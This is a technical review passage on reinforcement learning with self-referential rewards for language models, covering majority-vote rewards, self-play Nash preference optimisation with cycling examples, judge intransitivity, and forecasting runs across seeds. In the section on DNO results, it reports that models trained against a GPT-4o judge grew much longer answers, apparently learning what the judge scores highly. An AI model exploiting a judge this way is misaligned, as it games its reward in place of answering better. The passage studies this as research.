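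TRUER, the method of Shen and colleagues, uses a small set of problems with known answers as its anchor. They train a second model on these problems to judge solutions, giving extra weight to majority answers that are wrong and minority answers that are right, and then freeze it. During training on new problems, the frozen model judges the most common answer. If it rejects that answer, it judges the second most common. If it rejects both, the whole group receives a reward of zero and produces no update.

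Targeting rewards for wrong responses made sense, because these made up 82% of all reward errors towards the end of a plain-voting training run on MATH-500. When Shen and colleagues applied plain voting and TRUER to the same 92,160 responses, TRUER rewarded 73% fewer wrong responses but more often failed to reward right ones. Accuracy was higher with TRUER than with plain voting in all nine configurations they tested.

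The size of the gain depends on the judge. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 56.1% on a set of competition problems with plain voting and would have reached about 64.6% with true answers. A judge of the same size raised the result to 57.1%, and a 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to 59.4%. Part of the larger judge's benefit may come from its own knowledge rather than from the labelled problems.

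Early stopping uses known answers without putting them in the reward. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Training would still have collapsed if it had continued, but accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so this small sample was enough to choose a good version of the model.

Shafayat and colleagues tested a curriculum that kept only the easiest third of DAPO, and the model trained on it for three passes without collapsing. Those three passes took about as many updates as one pass through the full set, in which the decline had begun roughly halfway. Accuracy reached a level comparable to training on the full set with true answers.

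They chose the easy problems in two ways. The first was to select by the untrained model's success rate, which requires correct answers and directly removes problems likely to start on the wrong side of the boundary. The second was to select by how strongly the untrained model's votes agree, which requires no answers and worked about as well. This second method depends on agreement and correctness going together at the start, and it keeps any problem on which the model is confidently wrong.

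## Rewards for beating the model's own answers

A majority vote needs answers that can match exactly, such as numbers. For an essay or a piece of advice, the trainer can show a judge, usually another language model, two of the model's responses to the same prompt and reward each with the probability that the judge prefers it. The judge's preferences stay fixed, which gives the reward outside information that majority voting lacks. But both responses come from the model being trained, so the standard that a response has to beat still changes as the model does.

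### A reward that always averages one half

Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the probability that the judge prefers response $y$ to $y'$. The judge must prefer one of the two, so $P(y \succ y') + P(y' \succ y) = 1$. When both responses come from the same policy, the average reward is therefore one half, whatever the policy.

Suppose the better of two possible answers wins 70% of their comparisons. As training raises the better answer's share of the model's outputs from 10% to 90%, the average reward for competing against its own current answers stays at 0.5. The progress is visible only against a fixed opponent, such as the starting policy, which the final policy would beat 66% of the time.

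Performative optimality is no help here, because every policy ties for the best score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead treat training as a game. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning a comparison. The solution is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

When both players choose $\pi^*$, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. No other policy beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In the terms of performative prediction, $\pi^*$ is stable because it is a best response when the opponent is also $\pi^*$.

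### Preferences that no score can describe

If the judge's preferences follow from a hidden score for each response, the highest-scoring response beats all the others, and always giving it is an equilibrium. But preferences can be intransitive, with A usually beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. No set of scores can produce this cycle, but a group of people can, even if each person's preferences are consistent. If three people rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB, each answer beats the next one in the cycle by two votes to one.

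Munos and colleagues give an example with three answers and three groups of people. Each group cares about only one pair of answers, and together their preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a score fitted to their preferences puts one answer slightly ahead, and training on that score produces only that answer. A small change in the group sizes would switch the policy to a different answer. The Nash equilibrium gives the three answers shares of 35%, 35% and 30%, and these shares change gradually with the population.

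### Three answers that beat each other in turn

Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, while identical answers split their comparisons evenly. The policy produces A, B and C with probabilities $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.2$. A's win rate is half of 0.5 plus all of 0.3, or 0.55. B's is 0.35 and C's is 0.6, so C's share grows fastest in proportion to its size, even though C is the rarest answer.

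With a natural gradient and tiny steps, the logarithm of each share grows at a rate equal to its win rate minus one half:

$$\frac{d\ln a}{dt} = \frac{b-c}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\ln b}{dt} = \frac{c-a}{2}, \qquad \frac{d\ln c}{dt} = \frac{a-b}{2}.$$

These rates add up to zero, so the product $abc$ stays at 0.03. At the equilibrium, where all three shares are equal, the product would be 1/27, or about 0.037, so the policy can never reach the equilibrium and circles it forever, favoring A, then C, then B, then A again. The reward only transfers credit between responses, so the update is not the gradient of any objective, as with the transfers in some diversity rewards.

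Finite steps make matters worse. The usual multiplicative update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) = \frac{\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}}{Z_t},$$

where $P(y \succ \pi_t)$ is the win rate of $y$ against the current policy, $\eta$ is the step size, and $Z_t$ makes the shares add up to one. The three win rates always sum to 1.5, so each step multiplies the product of the shares by $e^{1.5\eta}/Z_t^3$. Since $Z_t$ is the policy's average of $e^{\eta \times \text{win rate}}$ and the average win rate is one half, convexity makes $Z_t$ at least $e^{\eta/2}$. The product therefore falls at every step away from equilibrium, and the policy spirals outward.

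A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model can reverse this. The table uses $\eta = 2$ and shows percentages for A, B and C. In the last column, the penalty has a weight of $\tau = 0.2$ and the reference model gives the three answers equally often.

| Step | No penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 30, 20 | 50, 30, 20 |
| 5 | 18, 16, 66 | 27, 38, 35 |
| 10 | 10, 80, 9 | 35, 31, 34 |
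| 16 | 90, 3, 7 | 34, 34, 32 |

Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{(1-\eta\tau)^2 + \eta^2/12}$. This factor is 1.15 without the penalty and 0.83 with it. At this step size, a penalty weight below about 0.09 would not stop the spiral.

The penalty also moves the equilibrium if the reference model favors some answers. With the starting shares as the reference and a penalty weight of 0.1, the equilibrium shares of A, B and C are 37.5%, 27.8% and 34.7%. Always answering C would beat that policy 55% of the time.

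### Why the average policy is not enough

In *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fit a language model to the multiplicative update. Their method, SPPO, samples several responses per prompt, estimates their win rates with a preference model, and adjusts each response's log-probability accordingly. They apply the no-regret argument from performative prediction to prove that the average of the policies from all rounds approaches the Nash equilibrium.

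In the run without a penalty, averaging the 17 policies from step 0 to step 16 gives shares of 39%, 35% and 26%, and no answer beats that mixture more than 54% of the time. But always answering C would beat the last policy 93% of the time. The guarantee applies to the average, so a developer who deploys only the last model gets no benefit from it.

Another common guarantee is that each exact update produces a policy that beats its predecessor at least half the time. In the same run, the step-10 policy beats the step-5 policy in 67% of comparisons, and the step-16 policy beats the step-10 policy in 79%. Yet the step-16 policy loses to the step-5 policy 72% of the time. A policy can keep beating recent versions while regaining a weakness that training had already removed.

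*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) points out a gap between theory and practice in Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). The theoretical algorithm returns a uniform mixture of all its policies. The practical version keeps one checkpoint and "does not inherit" the theoretical algorithm's guarantees.

### Making the last policy converge

Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD keeps a KL penalty towards a reference model, but each update compares the policy's responses with those of a different opponent, a blend of the current policy and the reference model. The last policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game, and its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ updates. With $\tau = 0.1$, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.1 takes about 8,000 updates.

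Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, call the reference model a magnet and update it during training. Each phase moves the policy toward the equilibrium for the current magnet, then resets the magnet to match the new policy. In the three-answer example, the first phase ends at the shares calculated above, and C beats that mix 55% of the time. After a second phase, no answer beats the new mix more than about 51% of the time. Repeating these phases leads to the equilibrium of the original game.

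Their language-model version instead freezes the opponent together with the magnet during each phase. If a phase runs to completion with a penalty weight of $\alpha$, the new policy is the old one with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{\text{win rate}/\alpha}$ and rescaled. This is the multiplicative update with $\eta = 1/\alpha$, which spirals outward on the three-answer cycle, so the convergence theorem does not cover the procedure they ran.

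In an extragradient method, the trainer takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, and uses those win rates to update the original policy. On the three-answer cycle with $\eta = 2$ and no penalty, this multiplies small distances from the equilibrium by 0.88 per update, compared with 1.15 without the trial step. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) prove in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that random noise in the win rates adds a constant error without changing the rate of convergence. However, their theorem only covers step sizes up to $1/(\beta + 2|\mathcal{Y}| + 1)$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible responses. This limit is about 1/7 for three answers and practically zero for a language model, which has an astronomical number of possible responses.

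A proximal-point method adds a second KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a recent copy of itself. The trainer approximately solves the game with both penalties, updates the copy, and repeats. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) shows that plain self-play policy gradients converge if the original penalty is strong enough, and that adding the second penalty removes this condition. The paper leaves open whether plain self-play is unstable under a weak penalty or the proof just doesn't cover that case. Unlike most analyses in this area, this one allows the probabilities of different responses to depend on shared parameters, but it assumes that a small gradient means the policy is nearly optimal, which may not hold for neural networks.

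*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, which corrects each step using the previous step's win rates. The convergence result requires an equilibrium in which every possible response has positive probability. This is unlikely for a language model, because a nonsensical response that loses to every other response has zero probability at equilibrium.

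| Method | What converges | To which equilibrium | Guaranteed speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Average policy | Original | Gap shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ |
| Nash-MD | Last policy | Penalized | KL divergence shrinks as $1/T$ |
| Magnetic, fixed magnet | Last policy | Penalized | Constant factor per update |
| Magnetic, moving magnet | Last policy | Original | No rate |
| Extragradient | Last policy | Penalized | Constant factor per update |
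| Extragradient, weak penalty | Last policy | Within $\epsilon$ of the original | About $1/\epsilon$ updates |
| Proximal point | Last policy | Penalized | Constant factor per outer round |
| Optimistic weights | Last policy | Original | Constant factor after an initial phase |

Weakening the penalty brings the two equilibria closer together, but standard iterative methods can then incur much larger losses during learning. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that these losses can grow exponentially with the inverse of the penalty weight because the methods explore too little. Their own method avoids this exponential growth by exploring deliberately.

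### Results with language models

Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts for ten epochs and reported the two best checkpoints for each method. The extragradient model beat the reference model in about 77% of comparisons, against 73% for Nash-MD and 70% to 72% for the magnetic method. In direct comparisons, it beat the magnetic method 51% to 53% of the time. The same judge supplied the training signal and the test results, so these figures measure how well each method matched that judge's preferences.

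Tiapkin and colleagues tested 4-billion-parameter Gemma models with a separate, larger judge. Their practical proximal method, Nash Prox, replaces the recent copy with a running average of the policy's parameters. It beat plain self-play in 56% of comparisons. It also beat online DPO, which applies direct preference optimization to fresh pairs of the model's responses, in 53%. Online DPO isn't designed to find the equilibrium and diverged in a simulated intransitive game, but it still beat plain self-play 53% of the time when used to train language models. Success in small intransitive games therefore doesn't reliably predict which method produces the better language model.

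Updating the opponent improved results in Wang and colleagues' experiments. After three rounds with an updated opponent, their 2-billion-parameter model won 79.5% of comparisons with the initial model and lost 9.6%. Training on the same number of prompts without self-play gave 30.1% wins and 15.7% losses, with ties in the rest. The researchers conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent.

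Tsai and colleagues ran three rounds of practical DNO on two models. In each round, GPT-4o scored six responses to each prompt, five from the model and one from GPT-4o itself, and the trainer used pairs of responses with clearly different scores. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval and the average response length in characters.

| Round | Llama 3.1 8B | Length | Mistral 7B | Length |
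|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 2,237 | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| 1 | 39.0% | 3,281 | 9.9% | 2,424 |
| 2 | 41.6% | 3,626 | 13.6% | 5,365 |
| 3 | 45.3% | 3,786 | 18.4% | 7,506 |

The gains are large, but GPT-4o scored the training responses, judged the test and wrote the answers the models were compared against. Each result also comes from only one run. Mistral's adjusted win rate against the older GPT-4-0613 fell from 38.7% to 38.2% in the last round. The models' responses grew longer, which suggests that the models learned which features the judge scores highly as well as how to answer better.

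This procedure is also less self-referential than the theory, because GPT-4o's responses provide a fixed reference point. DNO was designed for intransitive preferences, but its practical version removes them before training on each batch by using numerical scores, which cannot form a cycle.

### How often preferences form cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested judges on responses from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate for three models of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that random choices would give. Some of the intransitivity came from a bias towards responses in a particular position. When Xu and colleagues averaged over both response orders and all instructions, they found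 no cycles among 20 models.

*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found lower rates when four judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. When the judges assessed coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of all sets of three summaries formed a cycle. Because eight summaries make 56 sets of three, even these low rates left a third to a half of the documents with at least one cycle. For one judge and one document, however, 17 of the 56 sets were cycles. Better prompts may not solve the problem. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that earlier work with six prompt templates achieved only limited improvement.

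The evidence about people is less direct. Tiapkin and colleagues cite classic psychology studies in which individuals or groups had intransitive preferences, but these studies don't show how often people's preferences among a language model's responses form cycles.

Even a frequent cycle need not affect training. If one response beats each of the others more than half the time, its win rate is above one half against any policy that sometimes gives a different response. The multiplicative update then keeps raising its probability, even if the weaker responses form a cycle. The policy can cycle only if the best available responses are part of the cycle. However, a policy's own samples are often similar in quality, and Xu and colleagues found the most intransitivity among responses of similar quality.

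None of these language-model experiments reports a policy cycling back through earlier behaviors. The closest evidence comes from Tiapkin and colleagues' simulated games, where every method they compared with their own sometimes moved further from equilibrium during training. Zhou and colleagues describe their judge as intransitive because the magnetic method did worse than Nash-MD against the reference model but beat Nash-MD directly. No simple score could explain both results, but they don't form a cycle because both models beat the reference.

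The experiments were also poorly suited to detecting circling. Tsai and colleagues ran only three rounds, and Zhou and colleagues left comparisons between checkpoints of the same method out of their head-to-head results. A win rate against one fixed opponent can also miss a cycle. Comparing each checkpoint with much earlier ones from the same run would reveal it. In the three-answer example, the step-16 policy loses to the step-5 policy, which shows the cycle.

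## How far the trained behaviour can be predicted

A developer who trains against a self-referential target may want to know whether the run will settle, whether it would settle on the same behaviour from another starting model or random seed, and whether that behaviour can be calculated beforehand. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another. In the two-answer model of majority voting, every run settles on one of the answers, but near the boundary between them the result depends on sampling noise, so even someone who knew the starting policy exactly could not predict it.

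The trained behaviour can't be fully predicted from the reward code, because a rule such as "no longer than the median" doesn't set a particular length. The final median depends on the starting model, the prompts, the step size and the samples drawn during the run. Some cases are predictable, such as the four-letter task with a diversity bonus, but that policy had only four possible answers.

The effect of a run's starting point can also fade even if the run never settles. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* proves that if the size of the feedback gain never exceeds a fixed limit below 1, two runs with different starting points approach each other even while outside conditions keep changing. With a limit of 0.6, ten rounds reduce the gap between them to at most about 0.6% of its original size.

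In real models, pretraining can still affect which behaviour the model settles on. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models with 150 million parameters, pretrained on maths solutions in two formats and then fine-tuned with PPO, the method from which GRPO derives. One model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and switched to TinyGSM within one pass through the data. Another, pretrained on twice as much OpenMathInstruct1 data, started with a similar mix but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start. In most runs the model settled on the better-performing format, so initial accuracy was a useful but unreliable guide.

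### Estimating the feedback from two updates

If the feedback is linear and constant, two updates are enough to calculate where a run will end. In the model from *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, each update equals the previous one multiplied by the feedback gain. For a single statistic $x$, this gives

$$\hat g = \frac{x_2-x_1}{x_1-x_0}, \qquad x^* = x_0 + \frac{x_1-x_0}{1-\hat g}.$$

Suppose the statistic goes from 0 to 1.0 and then to 1.6. The updates are 1.0 and 0.6, so the gain is 0.6. The next updates would be 0.36, 0.216 and so on, and the statistic would approach $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$.

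This end point includes the effect of any penalty in the loss. With a quadratic penalty of weight 0.5, a ratio of 0.6 means the underlying feedback is $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. Without the penalty, the same system's stable point would be 15.

The estimate fails when conditions change between the two updates. Suppose the gain is 0.6 but the stable signal rises from 1 to 1.2 after the first round. The statistic then goes from 0 to 1.0 to 1.8, which implies a gain of 0.8 and an end point of 5, although the true end point is 3. A change in the gain can cause a larger error, because the gain multiplies the whole statistic and not only its latest change. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a rise in the gain from 0.60 to 0.61 adds 10 tokens to the next update, which may be as large as the update would otherwise have been.

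Averaging over prompts causes a similar error. Suppose half the prompts have a gain of 0.2 and half have a gain of 0.9, and the statistic first rises by 1 on all of them. The average rises by 1 and then by 0.55, which predicts an end point of 2.2, but the two halves end at 1.25 and 10, an average of 5.6. Estimating the gain separately for each prompt would avoid this error, but the estimates would be noisier.

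Noise in the readings affects the prediction even for a single prompt. If each reading in the first example has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimated gain has a standard deviation of about 0.2. The predicted end point is 1.7 for a gain of 0.4 and 5 for a gain of 0.8.

When training steps are small, each update is nearly equal to the last, regardless of the feedback. With a feedback of 0.6 and steps of 1%, each update is 0.996 times the previous one, which would be hard to tell from 1. With three checkpoints spaced 250 steps apart, the second change would be 0.37 times the first, and the formula for the end point still applies.

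### Errors that carry over between rounds

When a model produces its own training data, an error in one round affects the data for the next. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, calculate how these errors build up. Let $\theta_t$ be the model that unlimited data would give after $t$ rounds of retraining, and let $\hat\theta_t$ be the model from $n$ samples per round. If $G(\theta)$ is again the best model for the data that $\theta$ brings about, then

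$$\hat\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{t+1} = \big(\hat\theta_{t+1}-G(\hat\theta_t)\big) + \big(G(\hat\theta_t)-G(\theta_t)\big).$$

The first part is the sampling error of the latest round. The second part is inherited, because a slightly wrong model produced slightly wrong data. With many samples, the error is approximately normal with covariance $V_t/n$, where

$$V_{t+1} = \Sigma_t + J_t V_t J_t^\top, \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

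Here $\Sigma_t$ is the contribution of the latest round, and $J_t$, the matrix of derivatives of $G$ at $\theta_t$, acts as the feedback gain. With one parameter and a constant gain $g$, the variance approaches $\Sigma/(1-g^2)$. This is the earlier formula for a policy fluctuating around its fixed point, with the step size set to 1.

A 95% confidence interval that accounts for only the latest round's error is therefore too narrow. It should contain $\theta_t$ only 89% of the time with a gain of 0.57, and 61% of the time with a gain of 0.9.

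A more basic problem is that a developer who trains once gets a confidence region for $\theta_1$, the best model for the initial data, and the stable point may lie elsewhere. More data shrinks this region but doesn't move its center closer to the stable point. Gao, Wen and colleagues instead retrain for many rounds, then enlarge the region by an upper bound on the remaining distance to the stable point.

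One test used a small language model with a fast and a slow way of answering. A router with five adjustable parameters chose between them for questions from a maths benchmark and a commonsense benchmark. For each question, the router sampled a mode five times, and the model answered in each sampled mode. A fixed formula scored each answer, with 1 point for a correct one minus 0.1 per 1,000 tokens. The mode that produced the highest-scoring answer became the label for retraining the router. The labels therefore depend on the router, because choosing the slow mode more often gives that mode more chances to produce the highest-scoring answer.

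The table shows how often, over 10,000 repetitions, the stable point fell inside regions designed to contain it 95% of the time. The other tests simulated a lender whose rates affect who borrows and a school program that supports students with low predicted grades.

| Test | Average gain | Trained once | Retrained, latest error only | Retrained, inherited error included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, mild feedback | 0.01 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
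| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Student support | 0.13 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |

In the routing test, the ordinary region missed the stable point 15% of the time instead of 5%, although the feedback was weak. Retraining for 55 rounds solved this, and including the inherited error made almost no difference. It mattered only under strong feedback. There, the region based on the latest error contained $\theta_t$ itself 88.8% of the time, close to the 89% from the one-parameter formula. (Some figures exceed 95% because the enlargement is deliberately generous.)

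The stable router chose the slow mode 53% of the time, up from 50%, and raised the average score from 0.483 to 0.500. This is a gain on a real self-referential target, but the theory again requires a strongly convex loss, which fine-tuned language models lack. Without a known formula for how the data respond, the method also needs an extra batch of data for each parameter in every round, which is impossible with billions of parameters.

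### How much runs differ

In several recent studies, average accuracy changed little from seed to seed. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports three GRPO runs for each of two model sizes, scored on six maths benchmarks. Average accuracy was 48.4% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 58.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model, with standard deviations of just under half a point. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points for a 35-billion-parameter model trained to carry out machine learning tasks. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of an 8-billion-parameter agent differed by about 1.6 points on tasks similar to the training tasks and 2.0 points on others.

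Quantities that the reward does not constrain can vary much more between runs. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model had an average accuracy of 68.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Their average response length was 9,256 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,076 tokens, or 12% of the mean. A developer could therefore have predicted a fourth run's accuracy much more closely than its response length.

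Measures of variety can also differ between seeds. Across three GRPO runs in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), single-attempt accuracy on competition problems ranged from 7.6% to 8.7%. The chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts ranged from 43.3% to 47.8%, a wider spread in percentage points but a similar one relative to the average.

For some behaviours, even the direction of the effect is unpredictable. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation and measured how much its decisions depended on the content of its reasoning. With the same reward for correct decisions, three seeds gave scores of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, so a developer with only one run could have drawn a confident conclusion in either direction.

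Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about the author's own training runs, calculates how many seeds a reliable comparison needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. In Verma's runs $\sigma$ was about 5 points, so a 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per method and a 2-point gain nearly 100. With a $\sigma$ of 1 point, as in some of the studies above, 4 seeds would be enough for a 2-point gain. Detecting a 1,000-token difference in length would take about 18 at the variation found in *QLPO*.

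These figures are rough because three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. If the results follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one. A standard deviation is also a poor summary when some runs collapse and others do not, as happened with the two seeds of the correct-only length bonus. Most of these studies rewarded correct answers or completed tasks, so they provide little evidence of how much the seed matters when the reward target is a majority vote or a moving length budget.

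### Forecasting from the start of a run

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to accuracy on 1,000 held-out maths problems:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $C$ is the computing time used so far, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computing time at which accuracy has made half its total gain, and $B$ sets the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted accuracy over the next 50,000. In three independent runs of the same method, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

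The ceiling depended on more than the reward. In one comparison, calculating the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. The forecasts worked best for stable training methods. Some of the variants that Khatri and colleagues tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to earlier results would not have predicted.

Other studies also find that stable runs are fairly predictable. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports that curves fitted to the first 30% of training closely matched the rest. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model's pretraining loss strongly predicts its accuracy after a given amount of reinforcement learning, so some forecasting is possible before that stage begins.

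However, the choice of curve can matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted two formulas to the first 200 steps of two runs and extended both runs to step 350. The maths run stayed closer to the formula with no ceiling. The run on maths and code levelled off, so that formula increasingly overestimated its scores. Scores on individual benchmarks were also harder to predict than their average.

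The broadest test is less encouraging. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models and standard forecasting tools could predict 682 real training runs from the first 20% of each. On reinforcement learning runs, the best language model's error was 43% lower than that of repeating the last observed value, while the best curve-fitting tool's was 13% lower. Part of the language model's advantage came from reading each run's description and code. Without them, its error was 33% lower than that of repeating the last value.

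Failures were harder to foresee. Shortly before a run failed, with 2% of the training budget still to go, the best forecasters ranked it as riskier than a healthy run 73% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Zhao and colleagues allowed one false alarm per five healthy runs, the best monitor caught 41% of failures. (This leaves out a monitor based on the same KL threshold that had defined 38 of the 100 failures.)

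These forecasts also predict scores. Under the median length rule or self-play, the average reward can stay constant while the policy changes, so a perfect forecast of the reward would not predict the behaviour.

### Checks during training

Tracking raw quantities alongside the reward is a tested practice. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's reward held at 0.50 while its share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. For a self-referential reward, the quantities to track include accuracy on held-out problems, response length, the number of distinct answers and the share of groups in which all rewards are identical. The held-out set has to be large enough to measure accuracy reliably. One of Verma's checkpoints scored 66.7% on about 36 questions but 55.6% on 500. A short plateau in the reward is weak evidence that training has settled, since the reward in Verma's runs lagged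 behind the model's ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps.

Logging the threshold itself might help predict a run, but this is an inference from the theory that none of these studies tests. It takes almost no extra work because the trainer already calculates the value. If the threshold and the policy keep moving together with a constant gap between them, they are drifting. A developer can also score each new checkpoint against the threshold recorded at the start of training. That score would show progress that isn't visible in the live reward, just as a win rate against the starting policy does in self-play.

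Fixed majority labels kept training stable in experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, who used them as a training method. Using a frozen target to diagnose a run is an inference from that result. The developer would continue training two copies of one checkpoint, one with the live threshold and one with a frozen threshold. If answers keep shrinking only in the copy with the live threshold, the moving threshold is the likely cause.

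Comparing two frozen copies with different thresholds would also measure the feedback directly. In the earlier example, the policy's target length is $0.9b + 20$ tokens when the threshold is $b$. A copy frozen at 300 would settle at 290 tokens, and one frozen at 280 would settle at 272. The 20-token difference in threshold produces an 18-token difference in length, so the gain is 0.9 and the live run should settle at 200. Unlike the two-update estimate, this estimate of the gain is not distorted by outside changes that affect both copies equally. The predicted length is still sensitive to noise when the gain is near 1. If the second copy settled at 273 tokens instead of 272, the prediction would be 233 instead of 200.

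Running several seeds is tested practice for comparing methods, but three seeds are too few to rule out an occasional collapse. If one run in five collapses, three runs will all look healthy 51% of the time, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a collapse. Varying the seed also tests only one starting model. A developer who wants to know whether the end point depends on the start has to vary the starting checkpoint too. The need for this follows from the theory and the *Echo Chamber* results, but the practice is not yet routine.
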